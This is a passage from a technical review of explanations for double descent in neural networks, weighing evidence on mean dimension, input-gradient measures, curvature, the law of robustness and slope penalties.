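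Measurements on random noise might miss behaviour that matters for real digits, so Demyanenko and colleagues repeated them on the one-hidden-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, uniform inputs and pixel values taken from the training data. The peak was at the same network width each time. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so this check supports the position of the peak but not its height.

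With no wrong labels, the random-feature models had a clear peak in mean dimension but only a faint one in test error. Demyanenko and colleagues suggest using mean dimension as a warning of overfitting, since it needs no test data. But in their calculation with the best penalty, mean dimension peaks while test error keeps falling, so it would probably give a false alarm in some cases. A single value would also be hard to interpret, because the baseline differs between tasks and models.

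### Adversarial initialisation and robustness

Adversarial initialisation changes the function a network learns while keeping the data and the network the same, whereas the width experiments also change the number of parameters. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) introduced this method in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They first trained a network on random labels and then continued training on the correct ones. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. The network had moved only a short distance from the weights that fitted the random labels. With data augmentation and weight decay, the two starting points gave nearly the same test accuracy, 94.2% and 94.7%.

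Demyanenko and colleagues applied the method to a network with 1,000 hidden units and 20,000 MNIST digits. They first trained on random labels for varying numbers of epochs, then on the correct labels for 200 epochs. Longer pretraining led to higher test error and higher mean dimension. This is better evidence than a width sweep, since parameter count can't explain the differences. However, pretraining on random labels may change the function in many ways, so higher mean dimension could be a side effect of whatever raised the test error. A cleaner test would penalise mean dimension during training, which they mention only as a possible future use.

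They also measured how many randomly chosen pixels they had to flip before a network changed a correct prediction. Across widths, this number was lowest where the mean dimension was highest. They describe the test as robustness to adversarial attacks, but random flips are a much weaker challenge, since an attacker would choose the most damaging pixels. Some agreement is expected because mean dimension is itself an average response to flipped inputs, but the test adds the finding that sensitivity on static goes along with sensitivity on real digits.

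### Scaling the output

Multiplying a function by ten multiplies both its variance and every influence by 100, so the mean dimension doesn't change. Mean dimension therefore avoids the problem that geometric complexity has with growing confidence.

This only partly helps in the experiments with ten classes, where Demyanenko and colleagues measured log-probabilities, averaging over the classes. The log-probability of class $k$ is $f_k-\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$, where $f_j$ is the logit of class $j$. Doubling the logits doesn't exactly double the log-probability, so its mean dimension can change. The effect levels off in very confident networks, where the log-probability is close to $f_k$ minus the largest logit. Measuring the logits instead would remove the dependence on scale.

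### Linear functions

Mean dimension does not track the error peak in plain linear regression with independent inputs. The function $\hat w\cdot x$ is a sum of terms that each involve one input, so its mean dimension is exactly 1 unless all the weights are zero. It therefore stays at 1 even at the threshold, where the excess error diverges. Absolute deviation fails in the same way.

Mean dimension therefore can't explain double descent in general. At most, it can explain cases where overfitting takes the form of spurious interactions between inputs. This also follows from the random-feature formula, because the constant $c$ is zero for a linear activation function.

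The same limitation probably explains a mismatch between test loss and mean dimension in the random-feature model. d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the number of features $N$ at ten times the input dimension $d$ and varied the number of examples $n$. When the labels were very noisy, test loss peaked at $n=d$ as well as at $n=N$. They attribute the extra peak at $n=d$ entirely to overfitting the label noise. Demyanenko and colleagues reproduced this peak in the test loss but found no matching peak in the mean dimension. That makes sense if the noise mostly corrupts the linear part of the function, because an incorrect linear function still has no interactions between inputs.

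The mean dimension can also peak where test error does not. When there are many examples per input dimension, such as 30, it has a secondary peak where the number of features equals the input dimension, $N=d$. Near this point, some combinations of the random first-layer directions almost cancel. Output weights along these combinations add to the mean squared weight $q$ but contribute little to the output variance $Q$, so $q/Q$ rises. As the penalty increased, the main peak at $N=n$ disappeared before the secondary one. Demyanenko and colleagues don't expect the secondary peak in realistic networks, which rarely have so much data relative to their size.

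### Comparing architectures

A lower mean dimension isn't always better, because the function to be learned may involve interactions. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a standard three-input test function whose mean dimension is 1.24. The trained network's mean dimension was 1.241. A much lower value would have meant that the network had missed part of the function.

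They also compared three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, all with zero training error. Because pixels are correlated, they described each image by its principal components, which are uncorrelated, and swapped one component at a time between images. The output was the negative log-probability of the correct class.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58% |
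| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.18% |

This order is the reverse of what we would expect if lower complexity meant lower error. Similarly, as ResNets went from 18 to 50 layers, their mean dimension rose from 6.14 to 7.65 while test error fell from 22.43% to 20.98%. These comparisons use a different output and different inputs from the width experiments, so they don't contradict the peak that Demyanenko and colleagues found, but they do suggest that mean dimension can't rank networks of different designs. A likely reason is that recognising objects requires combining many parts of an image, and LeNet-5 has a low mean dimension partly because it never learned to do so.

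## Why larger networks may learn smoother functions

Geometric complexity, the empirical Lipschitz constant and the other measures of slope fall as networks grow beyond the interpolation threshold, although the training loss does not penalise steep functions. Researchers have proposed several causes: the finite size of gradient steps, the curvature of the loss, the speed at which wide networks fit their data, and the number of parameters itself. Parts of these explanations have been proved, but none of the proofs shows that the slopes of a trained deep network peak at the threshold.

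### Finite gradient steps as a hidden penalty

Gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ by $-h\nabla_\theta L$ at each step, where $L$ is the training loss and $h$ is the learning rate. With infinitely small steps, the weights would slide along a smooth downhill path. With finite steps they leave that path, and Dherin and colleagues build on an earlier result that they then stay close to the smooth path of a different loss,

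$$\tilde L = L+\frac h4\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2.$$

The extra term, called implicit gradient regularisation, penalises steep parts of the loss surface. For example, for one weight with loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ and $ha=0.1$, one gradient step multiplies the weight by 0.9. Over the same time, the smooth path for $L$ multiplies it by 0.9048, and the path for $\tilde L$ by 0.9003. The approximation is close only when $ha$ is small. At $ha=2$, the step multiplies the weight by $-1$ while the path for $\tilde L$ multiplies it by 0.018, so the approximation is unreliable in directions where the loss curves sharply.

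The second step of the argument connects this to the gradients of the network's logits with respect to its parameters. For one training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $\sum_k r_k\nabla_\theta f_k$, where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the residual $r_k$ is the predicted probability minus the label. Squaring the average over a batch gives terms of the form $r_k^2\|\nabla_\theta f_k\|^2$, which push the logit gradients down, and cross terms between different examples and between different logits. The argument holds only if these cross terms are positive or small compared with the squared terms.

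That condition can fail, for example in a two-class model. The residuals there are $r$ and $-r$, so the penalty from one example is $r^2\|\nabla_\theta f_1-\nabla_\theta f_2\|^2$, which is almost zero when the two logits have large but nearly equal gradients.

The residuals also limit when the penalty acts, because it is zero at every exact fit, however steep the function. It can therefore influence which exact fit training reaches only by changing the weights earlier on. Dherin and colleagues similarly expected in 2021 that the pressure would be greatest at the start of training, when the residuals are large.

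The third step goes from parameter gradients to input gradients. Theorem 5.1 of the 2022 paper states that a logit network with $l$ layers satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2\le\frac{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|_F^2}{T_1^2(x)+\dots+T_l^2(x)},\qquad T_i(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(d,k)}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1+\|h_i(x)\|^2}}{\sigma_{\max}(W_i)\,\sigma_{\max}(h_i'(x))}.$$

Here $d$ and $k$ are the numbers of inputs and logits, $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $h_i(x)$ is the signal reaching that layer, $h_i'(x)$ is its derivative with respect to the input, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The inequality holds because a small change in the input changes the signal at each layer, and a small change in that layer's weights could have the same effect.

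This is a theorem, but lowering the parameter gradients doesn't necessarily lower the slopes, because the denominator also changes during training. The argument by Dherin and colleagues requires the denominator to shrink more slowly than the numerator, which they expect early on, when the weight matrices are small.

A linear model shows why the condition matters. For $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the squared parameter gradient is $1+\|x\|^2$, which doesn't depend on $w$. The denominator is $(1+\|x\|^2)/\|w\|^2$, so the theorem reduces to the trivial inequality $\|w\|^2\le\|w\|^2$. With squared error, the per-example penalty only gives more weight to examples with large inputs. The 2021 paper says its result recovers the known preference of linear models for small weights, but that preference comes from starting at zero, as the minimum-norm solution shows, not from the step size.

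### The learning-rate and batch-size experiments

If the argument is right, the pressure toward smaller slopes should grow with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In 2021, Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates and measured each network when its test accuracy was highest. Higher rates gave a lower Dirichlet energy and a flatter loss surface. In 2022, Dherin and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size separately, and every network reached zero training loss. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy. They report very similar results with momentum and the Adam optimiser.

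These experiments are stronger than a width sweep in one respect, because the network and the data stay the same while the learned function changes. But they don't isolate the proposed mechanism, because a large step size also makes gradient descent unstable wherever the loss curves sharply, which by itself pushes training towards flatter solutions.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) makes this alternative precise for networks with one hidden layer. It shows that the solutions at which gradient descent can settle become smoother as the step size grows, and approach a linear function plus a constant. The result limits how much a function bends but not its slope, since a linear function can be steep. It is also a weak guarantee of low test loss when the network has many inputs. In the experiments in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for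 Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025), which used networks with a single input, large learning rates reached flatter minima with more regular functions, while small learning rates gave a lower training loss and overfitted.

Neither version explains the effect of width. In the double descent experiment, Dherin and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size at every width, so the penalty had the same coefficient in every network. The mechanism could still reduce slopes as width increases if the parameter gradients or the denominator in Theorem 5.1 changed with width in the right way, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

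### Curvature of the loss

Gamba and colleagues link input gradients to parameter gradients with a simpler inequality that uses only the first layer. Let $u$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's sums, before the ReLU. The input gradient is $W_1^{\top}u$, so its length is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|u\|$. The gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is $u\,x^{\top}$, whose length is $\|u\|\,\|x\|$. Eliminating $u$ and averaging over the training data gives

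$$\frac{x_{\min}^2}{\|W_1\|_2^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|_2^2,$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest training input. The inequality holds for any weights, as long as the first layer is not zero.

Curvature enters through the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its trace adds up the curvature in every direction. For a model with one output and squared error, the trace at an exact fit equals the average of $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$, so a flat minimum forces gentle input slopes unless the first layer's weights are large. Gamba and colleagues state a related theorem for the slope of the loss. Near a critical point of the squared-error loss,

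$$\frac{x_{\min}^2}{\|W_1\|_2^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2\;\le\;2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+\text{a smaller term},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any training example.

They then measured the curvature of their CNNs and ResNet18s at different widths. The trace peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it. The largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of $H$ and the size of the random fluctuations in the mini-batch gradient followed the same pattern. The CNNs on CIFAR-100 showed this pattern without added label noise. From this evidence, they suggest that curvature is the main factor controlling double descent as the number of parameters varies.

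The theorems give only an upper bound on input slopes, so a high bound at the threshold doesn't mean the slopes are high there. The curvature theorem also assumes squared error, while the image classifiers used cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks as a network grows more confident.

The peak in curvature also needs an explanation. Gamba and colleagues discuss the stability condition for gradient descent, which limits the largest eigenvalue of $H$ to $2/h$, where $h$ is the learning rate. All their CNNs used a learning rate of 0.005, so the limit is 400 at every width and can't produce a peak at one of them. They also trained with momentum, which changes the limit but doesn't make it depend on width.

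### Faster fitting and distance from the initial weights

Gamba and colleagues propose that wide networks are smoother because they fit their data sooner. All networks start with small weights and an almost flat function. A network that fits the data quickly may not need to move far from that starting point, so its function may stay simple everywhere, including far from the training images.

They tested this on the CNNs and ResNet18s from their width experiments by measuring how far each layer had moved. For layer $\ell$, the distance is

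$$\frac{\|\theta_T^\ell-\theta_0^\ell\|_F}{\|\theta_0^\ell\|_F},$$

the size of the change between the initial weights $\theta_0^\ell$ and the final weights $\theta_T^\ell$, relative to the size of the initial weights. In every CNN layer and most ResNet layers, the distance rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and fell afterwards. The networks had no weight decay or batch normalisation, either of which could have changed the weights for reasons unrelated to fitting the data.

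On noisy CIFAR-10, the CNNs reach the threshold at width 14 and the ResNets at width 5, but their parameter counts there are close. Interpolating between the sizes that Gamba and colleagues list gives about 76,000 parameters for the CNN and 69,000 for the ResNet, or roughly 1.5 for each of the 50,000 images.

Dividing the distance by the norm of a layer's initial weights exaggerates the fall beyond the threshold. Under the usual initialisation, this norm grows roughly with the square root of the width, so the ratio would halve between widths 16 and 64 even if the distance stayed the same. The division also makes the rise before the threshold look smaller, so the rise is more convincing than the fall.

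Linear models provide a rigorous version of the descent. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. Beyond the threshold, adding features to the same data never increases this norm, because the larger model could always keep the smaller model's fit and set its new weights to zero. This argument doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, whose features change during training, and even in a random-feature model a smaller weight norm doesn't guarantee a flatter function. For deep networks, the link between speed, distance and slope is a correlation, and all three could result from something else that changes with width.

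### What the number of parameters permits

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, makes no reference to training. It concerns every function that a model with $p$ parameters can represent. Suppose that $n$ examples with $d$ inputs have noisy labels whose variance is $\sigma^2$, and that a function fits them with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$, so that it fits some of the noise. Then with high probability

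$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The parameters must not be enormous, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. This condition means that a function of limited steepness takes nearly the same value at almost every input, as it does for high-dimensional Gaussian data.

The proof is a counting argument. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and is nearly constant on the data, it matches random $\pm 1$ labels with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions. The chance that any of them fits the labels is at most $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

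To fit 10,000 examples with 100 input dimensions each, a model with 10,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. The minimum falls to 5 at 40,000 parameters and to 1 at a million. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes $d$ times as many parameters as fitting it at all, where $d$ is the input dimension.

The law allows large models to be smooth but doesn't guarantee it. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth exact fit by placing a small bump of the right height at each training point, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers to describe. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find this function. It would also predict poorly, since it is zero except near the training points. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) describes the law as predicting only the potential existence of a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026)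 cites work in which random-feature models stay sensitive to their inputs at every size.

Measured slopes also don't follow the bound closely. In the CNNs of Khromov and Singh, the largest slope fell sevenfold between widths 10 and 40. The number of parameters rose about sixteenfold over that range, so the bound fell only about fourfold.

The law concerns the steepest point of a function and doesn't restrict its average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, like a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The law therefore doesn't directly imply anything about geometric complexity or the empirical Lipschitz constant.

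Researchers have since widened the law's scope. Peter reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU and weights of any size. A survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to common classification losses, which the image experiments need. Peter's theorem relaxes isoperimetry to allow inputs with heavier tails. The original bound still holds as long as $p$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about $61n$. For larger models, the lower bound falls like $1/p$ instead of $1/\sqrt p$, and for some input distributions no stronger bound is possible. These results are all lower bounds, so they leave open whether training finds the smooth functions that large models can represent.

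### Whether training or architecture favours smooth functions

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, studied this by drawing network weights at random, without training, until they found networks that classified every training example correctly. They then compared these with networks trained by SGD. Random search is so slow that they could use only two classes and at most 32 training images.

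With 16 MNIST digits, properly initialised SGD reached an average test accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 82.8% for random networks. Widening the networks improved the test accuracy of SGD but had almost no effect on that of the random networks. Widening also did not change the probability that a random network fits the data.

They also measured a quantity close to function variability, the difference between the two logits divided by the largest slope of that difference on the training and test images. This ratio estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary. It grew strongly with width under SGD but only slightly under random sampling. This is direct evidence that, in this setting, wide networks are smoother relative to their outputs mainly because of which exact fits SGD finds.

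The result may depend on the tiny datasets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate the typical test accuracy of networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data exactly, with up to 600 training images and ten classes. The networks' weights were all $+1$ or $-1$. On MNIST, with the base architecture, full-batch gradient descent beat the random networks by 30.2 percentage points with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. Doubling the width of the hidden layer also improved the random networks' accuracy on MNIST, by about two points at every dataset size. On Fashion-MNIST the gain was smaller, and there was none with 300 images.

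So architecture may account for part of the benefit of width, and its share may grow with the amount of data. But Pakman and colleagues didn't measure slopes. Both studies also cover only networks that fit their data exactly, so they can help explain the second descent but not why test loss rises before the threshold.

### Explaining the peak itself

The peak is harder to explain than the descent. The implicit penalty from finite step sizes has the same coefficient at every width, so the coefficient alone can't explain a peak at one width. The law of robustness comes closer. It sets no lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of models too small to fit the noise, and its bound is highest for the smallest models that can. This would produce a peak if trained networks stayed near the bound, but they don't have to. Distance from initialisation and curvature do peak, but those peaks also need explaining.

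Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, derived a peak in test loss directly. They asked how much the loss on a new example falls when that example joins the training set. The weights shift by about $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell/(n+1)$, which lowers the loss on the new example by about

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell.$$

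If the model fits its training data exactly, the loss on the example afterwards is close to zero, so this drop is approximately the test loss. The drop can be very large when $H$ has a very small non-zero eigenvalue. Singh and colleagues prove a lower bound on test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. In linear regression, this eigenvalue is the smallest non-zero $\sigma_i^2$ of the data matrix divided by $n$, and a near-singular fit causes the peak. The bound extends this explanation beyond linear regression.

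To show that the bound diverges, they assume a single output, squared error, and numbers of parameters and examples that grow in fixed proportion. They also assume that:

- some new examples have a non-zero loss gradient;
- the part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals vanishes at the end of training;
- the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the parameter-gradient covariance stays within a constant factor of its initial value;
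- the parameter gradients at initialisation behave like independent random vectors without heavy tails.

The bound then diverges at a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, typically about one. More label noise raises the bound, and a penalty on the weights keeps it finite. Both effects match the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Singh and colleagues tested the prediction on small fully connected networks trained on MNIST1D, because computing every eigenvalue of $H$ is feasible only for small networks. With squared error, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue dropped towards zero where the test loss peaked, at about $Kn$ parameters for $K$ classes. With cross-entropy, the peak was at about $n$ parameters. Gamba and colleagues' thresholds were at about $1.5n$ parameters, much closer to $n$ than to $Kn$, which would be 500,000 on CIFAR-10.

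The theory approximates the effect of a new example as a small shift in the weights. This approximation is least accurate near the threshold, where the shift is large. The theory explains the peak better than the second descent, because a falling lower bound beyond the threshold doesn't guarantee that the test loss falls too. It also contains no input gradients, so it doesn't predict a peak in function variability outside linear models.

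Its experiments also appear to conflict with the curvature results. Under cross-entropy, Singh and colleagues found that all the eigenvalues of $H$, including the largest, fell to zero near the threshold. Gamba and colleagues, also using cross-entropy, found that the trace and the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues peaked there.

Training time may account for the difference. Singh and colleagues trained their networks for 40,000 epochs, whereas Gamba and colleagues trained their CNNs for 500. After 500 epochs, a network near the threshold may still predict some training images with low confidence, which keeps the curvature high. Much longer training raises this confidence and shrinks the cross-entropy curvature. Measuring the eigenvalues and the input slopes of the same networks throughout a long training run would show whether the peak in slopes outlasts the peak in curvature. If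 it does, low curvature can't explain why wide networks stay smoother than those at the threshold.

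## Whether low variability explains low test loss

In image classifiers, function variability peaks near the interpolation threshold and falls as networks grow beyond it, and so does test loss. Turning this pattern into an explanation of the second descent takes four premises:

1. Variability peaks and falls at the same model sizes as test loss.
2. Test loss depends on variability through a single U-shaped curve, whatever the size of the model.
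3. Changing a model's variability, with its size and training data fixed, changes its test loss.
4. No third factor drives both variability and test loss.

If all four premises hold, large networks predict well because training gives them functions that vary little. The width experiments mostly support the first premise, at least from the bottom of the first descent onwards. The other three have much less evidence.

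### Smooth networks that predict badly

In their study of loss sharpness, Gamba and colleagues deliberately looked for exceptions. They had found that a large CNN predicts the training label throughout a neighbourhood of each training image, even if the label is wrong. This should help where most labels are right and hurt where most are wrong, so they built two settings in which they expected wider networks to become smoother without double descent in test error.

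In the first experiment, they picked 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 at random and changed 80% of the training labels in those classes. They give the total as 20% of the training set, but it is 8,000 of the 50,000 images, or 16%. They then trained networks of increasing width and split the test images by whether their class was one of the 20. In large networks, the loss was flat around both correctly labelled and mislabelled training images. Test error showed double descent on the 80 untouched classes but not on the 20 corrupted ones.

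A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a wide network gives each test image the label of the most similar training image, and that both images belong to the same class. In a corrupted class, that label is wrong 80% of the time, so larger flat regions mostly extend wrong labels to more images. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, with 20% noise over all classes, the label is right 80% of the time, so larger flat regions help. Gamba and colleagues point out that a direct test would check whether the test images the network misclassifies are close to mislabelled training images. They chose the class-based experiment because it doesn't require measuring closeness.

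In the second setting, they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with random labels on every training image. Loss sharpness over neighbourhoods of the training images still peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell as the networks grew. Accuracy on test images stayed close to chance (10%).

Gamba and colleagues conclude that extra parameters make the loss smoother around the training labels, whether correct or not, but that this improves predictions only around the correct ones. They therefore say that smoothness explains double descent only when combined with its relation to generalisation, which holds when the share of wrong labels is fairly low.

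A defender of the variability explanation could reply that variability can matter only among models that fit informative labels. If the labels are random, no function can get below 90% error, so no measure of the function could predict differences in error. This is a fair answer to the second experiment, but it means that low variability predicts low test loss only given a separate fact about the labels.

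The reply works less well for the corrupted classes. Each had 500 training images, of which 100 kept the right label. If the 400 wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, each of those classes would get about four, and the right label would still be the most common by far. Such labels are informative, yet the smooth networks didn't show a second descent on these classes. A defender would need to define "informative" before seeing the test error to avoid a circular argument.

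Both experiments also report test error, whereas double descent concerns test loss, and the two can behave very differently when labels are random. The best prediction is then the same for every image, with a loss of 2.30 nats for ten classes, and a network that guesses confidently has a much higher loss. In linear regression, setting the signal $r^2$ to zero in the formulas for the minimum-norm solution makes the excess error equal to the variability at every model size. So when labels are pure noise, the flatter function has the lower test loss, even though there is nothing to learn. The random-label experiment therefore shows that smoothness can change without changing accuracy, but it leaves open whether test loss had a peak.

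Growing confidence may explain part of the fall in loss sharpness in both experiments. But Khromov and Singh saw the logit slopes themselves rise and then fall as width increased, at every share of shuffled labels.

### The scale of the logits

In linear regression, two models of different sizes can have equal variability and unequal error, which contradicts the premise that a single curve relates test loss to variability. In classification, doubling every logit quadruples geometric complexity without changing any predicted class. Rescaling the logits can therefore give any non-constant classifier any positive geometric complexity while its accuracy stays the same, so geometric complexity alone can't determine test error.

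This matters in practice because larger logits reduce cross-entropy loss once a network fits its data, so the logits can keep growing as long as training continues.

The table below shows this for a two-class model with the same margin (the right logit minus the wrong one) on every training image. The model misclassifies 5% of test images, and its margins on test images are the same size as on training images. Only the scale of the logits changes from row to row.

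| Training loss | Margin | Geometric complexity (first row = 1) | Test error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 1 | 5% | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 4.2 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.4 | 5% | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 16.7 | 5% | 0.46 |

Geometric complexity rises almost seventeenfold and test loss more than doubles, although every prediction stays the same. A plot of test loss against geometric complexity could therefore show a strong relationship that comes entirely from confidence. The values also depend on when training stops, so it is hard to compare networks from different studies or with different training times.

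Scaling could add to the rise in variability before the interpolation threshold, because networks gain confidence on the training data as they become able to fit it. But it explains the fall beyond the threshold poorly. In the CNNs from the loss-sharpness study, the training loss approached zero past the threshold, so the wide networks must have had large margins on their training images. Scaling alone would make these networks at least as steep as those at the threshold, but their measured slopes were lower. Khromov and Singh also saw the slopes peak with squared-error loss, which doesn't favour larger outputs.

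An obvious remedy is to divide geometric complexity by the square of a typical margin $\gamma$, which cancels the scale. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo tried a version of this in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real and with random labels for 100,000 steps with batches of 256 images, or about 512 passes through the data. Geometric complexity grew during training along with the gap between training and test accuracy. Normalising geometric complexity by the margin removed most of its growth.

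This suggests that much of the growth in variability during training is growth in scale. It may also explain why the empirical Lipschitz constant rose throughout training in Gamba and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The width experiments by Dherin and colleagues, the KTH group, and Khromov and Singh all measured slopes without dividing by the margin. Repeating their plots with a scale-free measure would show how much of the peak remains.

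### Whether label noise raises or lowers variability

Two results about label noise seem to contradict each other. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity falls as the share of wrong training labels increases. In their study of linear regions, Gamba and colleagues found that absolute deviation, which measures how far a function departs from a straight line, rises as that share increases. If variability explains test loss, it should presumably rise with label noise, because wrong labels make predictions worse.

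| | Dherin and colleagues | Gamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | geometric complexity | absolute deviation |
| Networks | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, six-layer network on MNIST | ResNet18 and eight-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 |
| Share of wrong labels | 0% to 25% | 0% to 100% |
| How they added the noise | once, before training | once, before training |
| When they measured | at the highest test accuracy | after reaching 100% training accuracy |
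| Effect of more noise | measure falls | measure rises |

The main difference is when the networks were measured. Test accuracy on noisy data usually peaks before a network has memorised the wrong labels. Dherin and colleagues therefore probably measured networks that had learned the general pattern and little of the noise, while Gamba and colleagues measured networks that had fitted all the noise.

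The scale of the logits could account for the fall. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The best prediction for an image then gives its true class a probability of $1-\alpha$ and each other class $\alpha/9$. The gap between the true logit and any other is

$$\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha/9},$$

which is 5.1 when 5% of labels are wrong and 3.3 when 25% are. If two networks differed only in this scale, the one with more noise would have a geometric complexity 2.4 times lower. It would be less confident because its labels are less reliable, and its decision boundary would be the same.

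Dherin and colleagues explain the fall differently. They cite a result that adding noise to labels during training with squared error penalises large parameter gradients, and argue that this penalty carries over to input slopes. But that result concerns fresh noise at each step, whereas in their experiments each wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise it.

Gamba and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels had a higher deviation than clean-label networks on at least 99% of the loops. However, the clean-label networks appear to have followed a different training recipe, with weight decay and a stopping rule based on a training loss of 0.19, so noise is not the only difference. The networks with different amounts of noise shared a recipe, and deviation mostly rose with noise among them too.

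So the two findings are compatible, and measuring geometric complexity at the end of Dherin and colleagues' runs would test this account. Their result still gives some reason to doubt the claim that low variability goes with low test loss. Training with a quarter of the labels wrong normally reduces the best test accuracy, so the networks with the lowest geometric complexity in that experiment were probably the least accurate.

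### Penalising the slopes directly

The most direct way to test whether variability affects test loss is to add it to the training loss as a penalty. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) traces this idea to Drucker and LeCun, who in the early 1990s penalised the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input to improve generalisation. The 2019 paper instead penalises the slopes of the network's outputs, partly to defend against adversarial attacks, and reports that this stabilises classification margins.

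A penalty on the logit slopes is a penalty on geometric complexity. For a batch of images $B$, the new training loss is

$$L_B+\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Dherin and colleagues tried it on two networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 hidden layers of 200 units | ResNet18 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Strengths $\alpha$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.00001 |
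| Random seeds | 5 | 1 |

In both cases, a stronger penalty lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy. Just shrinking the logits at the end of training can't explain the gain, since that wouldn't change accuracy. Dherin and colleagues also cite work by Sokolić and colleagues that found similar gains. The penalty results come closest to a controlled experiment of all the evidence for variability, because the data and the network stay the same while the penalty changes.

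The CIFAR-10 result is preliminary. Dherin and colleagues had to stop the runs before test accuracy peaked because the penalty made training so slow, and 10,000 steps is only about 26 passes through the data. The ranking at that point could reflect a faster start rather than a better final network. The MNIST result is stronger, but MNIST is an easy dataset, and neither experiment appears to have used wrong labels. The two experiments show that lower slopes can help a network of one size on clean data, but they don't show that lower slopes cause the second descent.

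Accuracy can rise with $\alpha$ only over a limited range, because a large enough penalty makes the function constant and leaves accuracy at chance. This fits a U-shaped relationship, but it also means that reducing variability helps only while variability is above its best value, as with ridge regression.

The success of such penalties is also poorly understood in theory, according to *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (2023). The paper offers a partial explanation, a 2021 guarantee by Ma and Ying that functions smooth in their input generalise well. It also describes a result for linear models in which a penalty based on finite differences favours solutions with a small sum of absolute weights. A penalty can therefore steer training towards particular solutions in ways that aren't obvious from its formula, and a gain in accuracy could come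 from that.

### A penalised width sweep

No published study appears to have penalised variability across a range of widths to see whether the peak in test loss disappears. The closest experiments penalise the weights. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that in certain linear regression models with equal-variance inputs, the best ridge penalty makes test performance improve steadily with more examples or a larger model. For a linear function, the ridge penalty is a penalty on geometric complexity, so the best penalty on variability does remove the peak in that setting.

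They also found that a tuned penalty on the weights can reduce double descent in neural networks. Lower geometric complexity might explain this, since Dherin and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty lowered it in a ResNet18. But a weight penalty also changes other things, such as the curvature of the loss and how far the weights move in training, so these results don't show that lower geometric complexity is responsible.

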